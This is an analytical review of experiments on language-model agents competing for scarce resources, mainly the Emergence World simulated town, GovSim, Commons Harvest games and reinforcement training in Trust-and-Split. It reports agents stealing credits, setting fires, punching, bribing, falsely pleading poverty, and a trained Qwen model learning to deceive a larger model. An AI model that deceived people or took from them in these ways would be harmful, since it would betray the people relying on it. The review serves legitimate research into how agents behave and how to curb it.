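Having less food can lead some models to take more from others. DECIDE-SIM provides the best evidence, because it tested the same models under the same instructions at three resource levels. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B used the forbidden grid more each time resources were reduced, and two of them still did so after Mohammadi and Yavari had made offences much rarer. However, the victims were people mentioned in a prompt, not other agents who could starve or fight back. DeepSeek-R1's plans do involve robbing another character, but they come from ten single days and were never carried out.

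However, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 took nothing or almost nothing when they were short of food or power. Several other models in DECIDE-SIM took roughly the same amount at every level of scarcity. The test that produced the most famous result, five attacks by GPT-4o in six trials, had no version with food for comparison.

The model an agent ran on affected its behavior far more than the amount of resources it had. At the low resource level of DECIDE-SIM, transgressions ranged from 0.1 per run with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The largest rise between the high and low levels in any single model was 11.6. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models would behave, but the gap between models is a good reason not to expect them all to behave alike.

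The experiment by Moroni and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because agents could either gather sugar or kill for it, and the sugar supply varied. But it covers only GPT-4o-mini, and its main findings are about whom agents attack. With small changes, the two-agent test would allow a similar comparison across eight models. It would need to place energy sources within reach, vary their number, and run many more than six trials per model.

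## Fifteen days in a simulated town: the Emergence World study

Agents in Emergence World can earn a living, beg, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. They die if they run out of energy, so they face a choice between work and predation that most of the controlled tests left out. But the rules of the economy were the same in every world, and only the language models varied. Emergence AI, a New York company, ran the worlds in March and April 2026, and Akkil and colleagues published the results that May.

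Each of the five worlds had ten agents with the same names, professions and starting credits. Four worlds each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. For up to fifteen days, the agents lived in a town with more than 40 locations, followed real New York weather and news, and kept diaries and long-term memories.

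### What an agent needs to stay alive

An agent's prompt lists four needs, each on a scale from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, influence and energy. Energy falls all the time, and it is the only need that kills the agent if it reaches zero. The prompt includes a warning about this in capital letters. To restore energy, an agent has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency, of which every agent starts with three.

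The honest way to get more credits is to win a grant. At regular intervals, the agents present their recent achievements at a landmark called the Victory Arch and vote on who deserves them. The town's constitution requires evidence, such as a blog post or a record of code that the agent ran. Income still depends partly on popularity, because an agent with many enemies may win few votes however much work it has done.

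Theft requires no votes, but the thief has to stand close to its victim. The thief takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, and then automatically runs home, where it can turn credits into energy. The tool's description doesn't mention any risk of the victim fighting back. Agents can tell whom to rob because each prompt lists the other residents' locations and approximate wealth.

The paper does not give the cost of recharging or the size of a grant, so we can't calculate how many days of life a theft provides. In its examples, agents who claim to be dying ask for a single credit, which suggests that even one credit was worth having. Agents start with three credits, so a thief can get at most three from an early theft, and can take ten only after grants or gifts have made somebody richer.

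The program does not punish theft. The victim and anyone nearby know who the thief is, and the victim can file a complaint at the police station. Agents can also vote for sanctions, including the removal of an agent, which amounts to a death sentence. Under Becker's rule, agents gain by stealing unless the others penalize them enough, for instance by denying a known thief their votes for the next grant. The public goods games gave little reason to expect language-model agents to be good at this.

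### Crimes and survivors

The crime totals come from the company's announcement, where Akkil and colleagues charted successful crimes over the fifteen days. They ran each world several times and reported one representative run.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Violations as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 5.3% |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 4.6% |
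| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 3 | from 0.04% (Claude) to 4.2% (Gemini) |

Agents survived in the worlds with the most crimes, including all ten in the Gemini world, while those in the nearly crime-free GPT-5-mini world all starved. Clay Tech's *I Was Skeptical of the Headline That Only Claude Hit Zero Crime* (2026) rightly objects to headlines that treated the number of crimes as a measure of how well each society did.

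The GPT-5-mini world is also a problem for the idea that hunger drives agents to steal. Ten agents starved within a week, yet they committed only two crimes between them, though all of them could steal. An agent below de Courson and Nettle's desperation threshold should have tried theft. But Akkil and colleagues report that these agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Some may therefore have died with unspent credits, much as the robot in the town without food died with most of its food uneaten.

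Crimes made up less than 5 per cent of the Grok agents' actions, a slightly smaller share than in the Gemini world, where every agent survived. Both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day, although crime started more slowly in the Gemini world. These figures don't support the news site SAN's report that Grok's agents died because they spent all their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. Their other actions must have had a lot to do with their deaths.

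Agents can die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so no one died from a punch in any world. An agent could not kill a neighbour outright for its resources, as Masumori and Ikegami's agents could in one move. At most, it could have starved a rival by taking the rival's credits or keeping it from its home.

*Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026) describes two fairly quiet days in the Grok world before a sudden explosion of crime, but the paper's log shows agents punching each other within hours of the start. A language model that searched the logs for violations flagged 414, including 144 by the end of the second day. That early count is too high because it includes failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but it does not suggest a quiet start.

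### Why the mixed world has two crime totals

News reports give 352 crimes for the mixed world. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, writes that the total levelled off there once seven agents had died. The paper gives 237 violations for the same world and breaks them down by agent:

| Agent | Role | Model | Thefts | Arsons | Other violations | Total |
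|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | resource strategist | Gemini | 9 | 28 | 77 | 114 |
| Mira | behaviour analyst | Gemini | 11 | 25 | 66 | 102 |
| Blackbox | intelligence specialist | Grok | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Horizon | explorer | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Kade | risk researcher | Claude | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchor | conflict mediator | Gemini | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Spark | innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
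| Anvil | capability architect | Grok | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genome | scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 24 | 55 | 158 | 237 |

Akkil and colleagues do not explain the difference of 115. One possible cause is that the description of measures in the project's online repository lists intimidation under crime, while the paper's definition leaves it out. But the 237 includes at least some intimidation, because the paper's account of Kade shows that its one "other" violation was a threat.

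The arson figures are inconsistent too. The table lists 28 arsons by Flora, but elsewhere the paper reports 56. If the table omits half of all arsons, the corrected total would be 292, still 60 short of 352. The two totals may also come from different runs, or one may include failed attempts.

The higher figure is better for comparing the mixed world with the other four, because the company's announcement gives it alongside their totals. Only the lower figure shows who committed which crimes. By either figure, the mixed world had far more crime than the Claude world and less than the Gemini world.

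### How much of the violence brought in credits

In the mixed world, 24 of the 237 violations (10 per cent) were thefts, 23 per cent were arson, and the remaining two thirds were punches and threats. Only the thefts took resources from another agent, so the other 90 per cent were not predation as defined above.

Thefts probably made up a larger share of the crimes in the Grok world. Tyl reports dozens of thefts, more than a hundred assaults and six arsons among the 183 crimes there. At most 76 of them, or about 40 per cent, were thefts, so most of Grok's crimes also brought in no resources. The paper gives no such breakdown for the Gemini world, which had by far the most crimes.

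Theft also moved fewer credits than voluntary transfers did. The mixed world had 24 thefts of at most ten credits each, so theft transferred at most 240 credits in total. Agents there voluntarily gave or paid each other 4.44 credits per agent per day. At that rate, ten agents would transfer 240 credits in less than six days.

Arson can affect a rival's survival. Agents can recharge only at home, and a burning building is closed for four hours, so setting fire to a rival's home should keep the rival from recharging during that time. Unlike an attacker in Gathering, the arsonist gains nothing from the rival's absence, except perhaps a weaker competitor for the next grant.

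Even some thefts had little to do with need. In the Grok world, Flora told Anchor threateningly that "tax evaders pay first" and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Flora's role was to design incentives that punish inaction, and it seems to have treated the theft as a tax. In the mixed world, Kade stole twice from an agent that had burnt down Kade's home.

The paper reports only totals, so readers can't tell whether agents were short of credits or energy when they stole. The program records an agent's balance whenever the agent steals or recharges, and Akkil and colleagues promise to release the logs. Researchers could then compare each thief's credits and energy just before a theft with its usual levels.

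The Emergence World study measures inequality among the survivors. The Gini coefficient was 0.48 in the Claude world, 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.59 in the mixed world. The mixed world had three survivors, and its coefficient was close to 0.67, the maximum for a group of three, so one agent must have held roughly nine tenths of the credits. It is unclear whether that agent got them through grants, gifts or theft.

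### False pleas of poverty

An agent can also get credits by lying. The Claude world, which had no crimes, had the most verified cases of this, with agents falsely claiming 18 times that they had no credits left. Typically, an agent wrote that it had nothing, would soon shut down, and needed one credit, when the town's records showed that it still had some.

Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible lies. They then checked each flag against the record of payments, thefts and grants. This check was necessary because the model had flagged several true accusations of theft and arson as fabrications.

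The check confirmed seven false pleas in the mixed world, four in the Grok world, three in the Gemini world and none in the GPT-5-mini world. These totals make the Claude world look more dishonest than it was, because its ten agents lived for all fifteen days, while Grok's agents died within about four. Claude's agents made about one false plea for every eight days of an agent's life, Grok's made about one for every ten days, and Gemini's made only one for every fifty.

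The 18 pleas also include duplicates, because the same message sent to five agents was counted five times. The classifier flagged another 11 statements in the Claude world, which were false claims that agents deliberately spread as part of an announced experiment. In total, the 29 flags came from about six episodes.

The false pleas could not have brought in much either. Agents in the Claude world voluntarily transferred about 120 credits over the whole run, and fraud would account for 18 of these if every false plea had brought in the single credit it asked for. The paper does not report how many of the pleas worked.

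An agent that begs under false pretences uses a lie to get credits that somebody else needed to live. This report does not class that as theft, because the giver agrees to the payment, and the crime count excludes it too. The repository's original list of nine measures had none for deception, though the paper later added one. Reports such as Angelo's presented the Claude world's zero crimes without mentioning the false pleas.

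Agents also tried to buy votes and pay for attacks, mostly without success. In the Grok world, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five worlds, only two vote trades went through, one of them without payment, and no bribes did. Zhang and Shang's agents also made more promises about resources than they kept.

### What the prompts suggest

Akkil and colleagues write that all agents received explicit bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the text they publish is less clear. The five articles of the starting constitution contain none of these bans. The prompt describes violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act, but neither bans deception or hoarding. The paper later classes deception among acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule".

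Some of the warnings also read partly like instructions. The prompt names the tool for stealing and explains how to use it before advising against it. It says that theft may damage relationships "if you get caught", although the tool's description says the victim will always know who stole from them. The arson tool is for use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording forbids arson in general but gives an agent three motives it could adopt.

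The word "character" may also matter because it suggests playing a part. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, agents made far fewer attacks after one sentence about a game was added. In another passage, agents read that passive observation drains energy and influence and that the city rewards action.

A line in the prompt lists punching, hugging, kissing and flirting among the ways to restore influence. Including punching could explain some of the violence, since some legal alternatives take effort. A blog post must pass an automatic check of its quality, length and illustration, and a proposal needs the support of most of the town. But hugging, kissing and flirting are legal and as quick as a punch, so an agent did not need to hit anyone to restore its influence.

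Blackbox, the specialist told to take what it can, and Anchor, the mediator told to use physical confrontations, committed only 12 of the 237 violations in the mixed world, including one theft. Flora and Mira committed 216. Flora's description mentions destabilising rivals, and Mira's job is to run social experiments on the other agents, but neither description calls for violence.

Blackbox and Anchor had the same instructions in the Claude world, where they committed no crimes, so the prompts alone did not make agents violent. This supports the study's main argument that the differences between the worlds must come from the models, since the prompts were identical.

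A model's crimes can depend on both the model and its environment, although Akkil and colleagues write that a high crime count under identical rules makes violence "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". Gemini may be especially responsive to talk of dominance, and its agents might have been as peaceful as Claude's without that line in the prompt. The study never changed the prompt, so it cannot show how much of the violence would remain with different wording.

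The prompts also differed in one line, "Your brain is powered by", which ended with the name of the agent's model. A model trained on text about Grok's reputation for provocation, or Claude's for caution, might act accordingly when told it is that model. The line may have no effect, but this would be easy to test by leaving it out or giving some agents the wrong name.

### Do violent neighbours make an agent violent?

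The paper's most widely repeated claim is that agents pick up bad behaviour from those around them, which Akkil and colleagues call *normative drift*. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but three violations in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. From this and similar comparisons, the researchers conclude that safety is a property of the whole population, not only of the model. Clay Tech, which is otherwise sceptical of the study, considers this its most solid finding.

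Kade committed all three violations, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. On the tenth day, after Flora had burnt down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade had taken 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation, compared with 4,122 in the mixed world.

That is very little evidence of a change. The three violations belong to one quarrel, so they are best counted as a single event. If Kade had been just as likely to have such an outburst in the Claude world, it would still have had about a 64 per cent chance of getting through 1,826 actions without one. The nine other agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast somewhat, but the difference is still only one outburst.

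Kade also looks more like it was retaliating than adopting a new norm from its neighbours. It attacked only the agent that had harmed it, set no fires, and committed no other violations in the rest of the run. In the Claude world nobody burnt down anyone's home, so no agent had the same reason to retaliate.

SAN reports that Claude's agents copied others and stole "to survive", and that a well-behaved model will eventually lose its restraint among badly behaved agents. Judging by the log, the motive was more likely revenge than hunger, and Kade stopped after two thefts. Claude's agents had lied about their credits in their own world, but none of the lies that Akkil and colleagues verified in the mixed world came from a Claude agent, which is evidence against the claim about lost restraint.

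Grok's agents changed much more. Violations fell from 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok world to 0.4 per cent (10 of 2,277) in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues think that the surrounding "low-violation majority" restrained them. Elsewhere, they praise the two Claude agents for doing research together despite the same town's "high-violation majority". Most of the town's agents rarely broke the rules, but two did so constantly.

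Grok's improvement could be partly due to the roles it played. In the Grok world, it played all ten roles, including Anchor and Flora, who were both involved in the fights of the first evening. In the mixed world, Gemini played those two, and Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. A fair comparison would use only these three roles in both worlds, but the paper does not report separate rates for them in the Grok world.

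Akkil and colleagues reply that violence depends on an agent's model rather than its role. Their example is the risk researcher, whose violation rate was 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok in the Grok world and 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. This suggests that the model matters, but the two risk researchers also had different neighbours. Within the mixed world, the three Gemini agents' rates ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent, so running on the same model did not make agents behave alike.

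Neighbours may also have reduced violence by Grok's agents without teaching them anything. A chain of retaliation, such as the exchange of punches between Blackbox and Anchor in the Grok world, needs at least two agents willing to continue it, and Grok agents in the mixed world more often met agents that were unwilling. Similarly, populations of Younger's programmed agents survived more often when the agents overlooked minor offences.

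The mixed world's crime curve may have flattened because the worst offenders were gone. According to SAN, Flora and Mira had become a couple and set several fires together, and the other agents proposed an Agent Removal Act to delete both. The act needed four votes out of five, and Mira voted for its own removal. Deleting both would have left three agents, which is the number that survived. Akkil and colleagues suggest instead that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint.

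Tyl places this episode in the Gemini world, but all ten agents there were alive at the end. The removal is one of the few cases in these studies where language-model agents seriously punished offenders. It came late and probably reduced crime by removing two agents rather than by deterring anyone.

To test for peer influence properly, researchers could place one Claude agent in the same role among nine Claude agents in some runs and nine Gemini agents in others, and repeat each version many times. They could also program one neighbour to burn down the agent's home in both versions. If the agent retaliated equally often in both, provocation would explain the result, and researchers would not need to assume that the agent had learned new norms.

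### Limitations and criticism

Akkil and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations than in their headline findings. They describe their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims and decline to rank the models. They report that the general pattern in each world was consistent across runs, but they don't say how many runs there were or how much the results varied. Every world began with the same ten agents in the same roles, so the results may depend on those agents and roles.

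The researchers chose cheaper models such as GPT-5-mini because the runs were long, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. They say the four models are in a comparable price class, which is debatable because Anthropic also sells a smaller, cheaper line, Haiku, that the study did not use. They also acknowledge that counting tool calls is an imperfect way to measure crime or good government.

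Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* includes comments from two outside researchers. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University said that long simulations are useful for finding possible failures, but that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. Adrian Kosowski of the company Pathway warned against reading too much into single runs. In his view, such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain a sudden change in behaviour.

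Some of the coverage was careless. The Live Science article attributes the 683 crimes to ten Gemini agents in one paragraph and to a single agent in the next. Clay Tech gives 204 crimes for the Grok world, but the company reported 183.

Clay Tech's main criticism is that Emergence AI has an interest in the result. The company sells control systems that use mathematical proofs to limit what a language model can do, and it concludes in its announcement that such systems must become a foundation of future autonomous AI. Clay Tech objects that the designers decided what tools the agents had and what counted as a crime, and then profited from the conclusion. It does not accuse the company of inventing data.

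The sales argument depends heavily on normative drift, because if a well-behaved model stayed well behaved around any other agents, customers could simply choose that model. The evidence that it doesn't is mainly Kade's quarrel with Flora, so the commercial interest is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence. The case for technical limits doesn't depend on drift, because the designers could have prevented every theft in all five worlds by removing the tool that allowed it, whatever the agents' models or neighbours.

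In its repository, the company announces a second season with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. The results could show whether each developer's models behave similarly from one generation to the next. To learn whether hunger makes these agents steal, the company would have to vary the size of the grants or the cost of energy while keeping the models the same.

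## Do language-model agents fight for the same reasons as trained agents?

An agent in Gathering that shoots its rival and a GPT-4o agent that kills its neighbour both get more to eat. The Gathering agent shoots because shooting raised its score over millions of training steps. Nobody trained the GPT-4o agent on the grid where it kills, so it must kill for other reasons.

| Question | Trained agents | Language-model agents |
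|---|---|---|
| Where does the disposition to attack come from? | the reward, through trial and error in the same world | human writing, the developer's later training and the prompt |
| Do attacks rise with scarcity? | yes in Gathering and the commons game | in some models; others hardly change |
| Do more capable agents attack more? | larger networks did in Gathering, but they cooperated more in Wolfpack | no clear pattern; the developer seems to matter more than size |
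| Does wording alone change behaviour? | no, because they read no text | yes, sometimes greatly |
| How does conflict settle? | territories where walls are easy to guard, otherwise continued fighting | submission to one ruler, removal of offenders or the death of the whole group |

The results on scarcity are hard to compare because scarcity shaped the policy during training in Gathering, whereas Mohammadi and Yavari changed the supply of power for models that were already trained. A closer comparison would train an agent with plentiful food and then cut the supply without training it further. Such an agent might go on gathering peacefully until the food ran out, because it had never learned that shooting could get it more food.

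Attacking also depends less on capability for most language-model agents. A trained agent has to learn to aim, but a language-model agent usually attacks by filling in one line of a form, which a weak model can do as well as a strong one.

A fairer comparison would put both kinds of agent in the same game. Researchers have come close by placing language models in games designed for trained agents and by training language models on the game's score.

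### Sharing a lake

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024 to test whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. A run lasts at most 12 months.

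Five agents that catch 10 tons each leave 50 tons in the lake, which grow back to 100. If one takes 15 instead, the lake recovers only to 90, and all five must cut their catch to 8 tons the next month to refill it. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 3 tons and each of the others loses 2. If all five take 15 each month, they empty the lake in the second month.

Agents in GovSim have the same motive as those in Gathering, to get the food before a rival does, but unlike them have no way to attack. They also cannot steal, and the fish belong to no one until caught. The game therefore measures restraint rather than predation.

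*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term consequences of their catches. Perolat and colleagues' trained agents also depleted their shared resource, but they did so after becoming good at harvesting, so growing skill can lead to the same collapse as poor foresight.

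*Kant-Q* (2026) puts trained agents on GovSim's lake. Its learning algorithm chooses one catch for all five agents, so none can take more than the others. Each catches 120 tons over the year, an average of 10 tons a month. GovSim originally gave its language models a similar idea by adding a line to the prompt about what would happen if everyone took as much as the agent was about to take. That line did not force the models to take equal catches, so a model could read it and still overfish.

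Some successors to GovSim model something closer to predation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces SovSim, where one agent has the formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents write their own fishing rules and can pass a law that removes a member. In the harshest version, where the catch cannot feed all five, such a law could save the rest. The agents readily drafted such laws but almost never passed them.

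Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to remove rivals when apples ran low, which made the apples last longer. The fishing agents drafted a law that would have removed rivals too, so they didn't reject the idea for lack of understanding. They may have had moral objections, since they voiced ethical concerns throughout, or each may have feared that the next law would remove it. They also needed a vote to pass the law, whereas any of Perolat and colleagues' agents could shoot a rival on its own.

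### Language models in the commons game

Commons Harvest is a later version of Perolat and colleagues' game that keeps the regrowing apples and the beam. It is part of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games for testing groups of agents. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) translated the game into text so that GPT-4 could choose the actions.

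Mosquera and colleagues ran each version ten times with three agents and changed only how the prompt described the agents' personalities. Agents attacked least when the prompt told them to cooperate, and they also earned the least. The researchers explain that the models seemed to equate cooperation with never attacking, even when an attack was the only way to stop somebody from stripping a tree. Agents with no stated personality earned the most. Selfish agents attacked often, but less often when the prompt also defined selfishness. The researchers could not explain why the definition reduced attacks.

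In another version, all the agents were told in the prompt that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish. The other two then aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at him. These agents used the beam partly to punish, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did, but they acted on the prompt's description of Pedro rather than on a record of what he had done.

Mosquera and colleagues also put two language-model agents in the same orchard as two bots trained by reinforcement learning. The bots attacked almost five times as often. But the researchers chose bots whose training had made them greedy and aggressive, so the result does not show that trained agents are generally more violent. The counts are also hard to compare, because a bot chooses again at every move while a language model chooses a whole journey at once.

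The bots and the language-model agents attacked in different circumstances. The bots fired more when they could see no apples, even when nobody was in front of them, and seem to have learned that this is a good time to shoot. In the runs where language-model agents outscored a bot, they tended to target whichever competitor was eating from the same tree.

Having three agents share a single tree is a natural way to test the effects of scarcity. In these runs, the cooperative agents ate a little more slowly and kept the tree alive slightly longer, but no group managed it well. Mosquera and colleagues compare rewards and remaining apples, which can't be used to tell whether scarcity led to more attacks.

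### The same prompt with different neighbours

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on a harder version of the game. Leibo, who led the Gathering study, is a co-author. The agents were in an orchard and had to discover how much each kind of apple was worth. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each could carry written lessons from one trial to the next. A hit from the beam sent an agent back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps.

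Every team ate the orchard bare before the end of every trial. Teams of Claude agents were the most restrained. They kept the orchard alive much longer than the others and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. But the Claude agents became less restrained with experience. From the third trial on, almost all of them had noted that saving apples was not worthwhile because others ate them.

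Guo and colleagues then put one Claude agent among four agents running on other models, with the same prompts. The Claude agent no longer showed restraint, and one of its notes reads, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Its score fell to about the level of its neighbours', and the orchard died as quickly as it did in teams without Claude.

A second game gave the opposite result. Apples there grow only if somebody cleans a river, which takes time away from eating. Among the same four neighbours, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, even though two of the others had almost stopped. It earned far less than in a team of Claude agents, while the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

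The payoffs can explain both results. To measure them, Guo and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna play every mixture of selfish and public-spirited agents. In the orchard, a selfish agent earned more than a public-spirited one no matter how many of the others were public-spirited. At the river, a lone cleaner earned more than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned, because there were no apples without cleaning. An agent that cares only about its own score should therefore give up restraint in the orchard but may still clean the river when nobody else will. The comparison used only three maps per game, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

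The study has less evidence on violence, because it mainly measures apples, cleaning and how long the orchard survives. One log shows that agents did use the beam. In the first trial, an agent running on GPT-6-Sol had set out to shoot another agent by step 10, when most of the apples it had seen in the nearest patch were still on the trees. By step 40, it had been hit three times. A single log cannot establish a difference from Perolat and colleagues' agents, but it shows that a language model may attack before there is a shortage. Claude wrote in one note that hitting the agent that stripped most of the trees "once or twice did not stop it".

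### Models that write the rules for fighting

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering and improve them three times. After each attempt, the model received either the average score alone or the score plus the four measures that Perolat and colleagues had used: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both cases, Gallego instructed the model to maximise the score.

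Models given only the score wrote elaborate combat systems. Those given the extra measures divided the map so that each agent picked the apples closest to it, and no agent fired. The two approaches scored almost the same. Gemini's agents together collected 4.58 apples per step with the score alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53.

The score therefore gave the models little reason to prefer peace to combat, and the extra information seems to have determined which they chose. That information included a measure called "peace" and its definition, which may have worked as a hint even though the prompt did not set peace as a goal.

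This conflict is also unusual because all ten agents ran the same program. An attack that won apples for one copy took them from another, so that transfer alone could not raise the average. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, acknowledges that cooperation in such a setup comes from improving a joint result and need not survive among self-interested agents. The peaceful territories therefore do not show that Claude or Gemini would refrain from shooting an agent that ran a different program.

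### Training language models on the score

Reward has a more direct effect when it changes the model itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, players divided hats, books and balls.

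The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

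If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five, so the player with the winning hand scores 50 and the other scores 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the scores are 100 and 0, an average of 50. When the player with the losing hand claims everything instead of nothing, that player gains 5 points and the other loses 50. This makes the group poorer in the same way theft does, although it isn't theft, because nobody owns the coins before the split.

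In the basic training method, copies of a model play many games from the same random starting conditions. The algorithm then makes a copy's choices more likely if they came from games in which that copy scored better than average. Only a copy's own score counts in its training.

Every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first earned more than greedy players but lost this advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

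Some models also learned to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they did not train and set to low reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For instance, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the large model would accept this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern.

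### Rewarding cooperation without inviting exploitation

The simplest remedy is to reward each player for the two players' combined score. Agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took advantage of them. A better method was *Advantage Alignment*, which adjusts what a model learns from each choice. The *advantage* of a choice, written $A$, is how much better things went after it than they usually do. Ordinary training reinforces a choice according to the agent's own advantage. The new method uses

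$$A^{\text{own}}_t + \beta\gamma\, A^{\text{other}}_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^{\text{own}}_k$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent's recent rounds have gone. If they have gone well, training favours choices that also help the other player. If they have gone badly, it favours choices that hurt the other player. The agent learns something close to tit-for-tat: it cooperates, punishes greed, and returns to cooperation when the other player does.

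The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on combined score | Trained on combined score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on combined score | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
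| Advantage Alignment | Trained on combined score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earns 50.6 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 30.0 against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, so it has good reason to change its behaviour. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. However, the last row shows that Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than their share from partners who never retaliated.

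The method also fails fairly often. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents, although every run did without the extra term. With a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs began to produce garbled output. The method also needs access to the other player's advantages during training, which a company would probably not have if the other player belonged to a competitor.

Small neural networks show the same pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make them greedy in the prisoner's dilemma. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that its method beat all the alternatives tested in Commons Harvest, where five copies of an agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. That result comes from the best of ten trained agents, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

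Reward training can therefore make language models more exploitative, at least in these games, despite the cooperative habits they learned from text. The models in Emergence World were not trained this way on the town's economy. Their agents could learn about the returns to theft only by reading and remembering, which may affect behavior much less than reward training does.

### Incentives or a role?

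One reading of these results is that incentives explain predation in both kinds of agent, and that language models differ only in their starting habits, which experience or training can change. Developers generally train their models to be cooperative (Wu, Peng and colleagues, *Shall We Team Up*, 2024), so a model may behave well at first even where greed is rewarded. Claude's change of behaviour in the orchard and the drift to greed in training both support this reading. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models playing against 240 classical strategies detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds and changed their own in response, but they adapted less well than humans to changes in the environment.

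On the other reading, a language-model agent acts out a role that the situation suggests, and payoffs explain little of its behavior. This would explain why GPT-4o attacked less after Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence about a game. It would also explain why GPT-5-mini's agents starved in a town where they could steal, if they were playing law-abiding citizens.

Several other experiments show that wording strongly affects what agents do, but they don't show which reading is right. Wu and colleagues asked 24 GPT-4 agents to guess two thirds of the average guess, with a dollar for everyone who tied for the closest. Their guesses became more alike as they talked, since a common guess earned each of them a dollar. Agents told to cooperate all made the same guess after one round of talk, while a selfish persona made the guesses more spread out. But telling an agent what to care about changes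 its goal, much as a reward does. Guo and colleagues' selfish and public-spirited agents also differed only in such an instruction. The sentence about a game is a cleaner test of role-playing because it sets no goal, but that test had very few trials.

The second reading can also explain Claude's behaviour in the orchard. These agents receive their experience as text, so an agent whose notes describe rivals stripping every tree is reading a different story from one whose notes describe patient neighbours. Guo and colleagues kept the instructions the same, but the text recording the agent's experience still varied.

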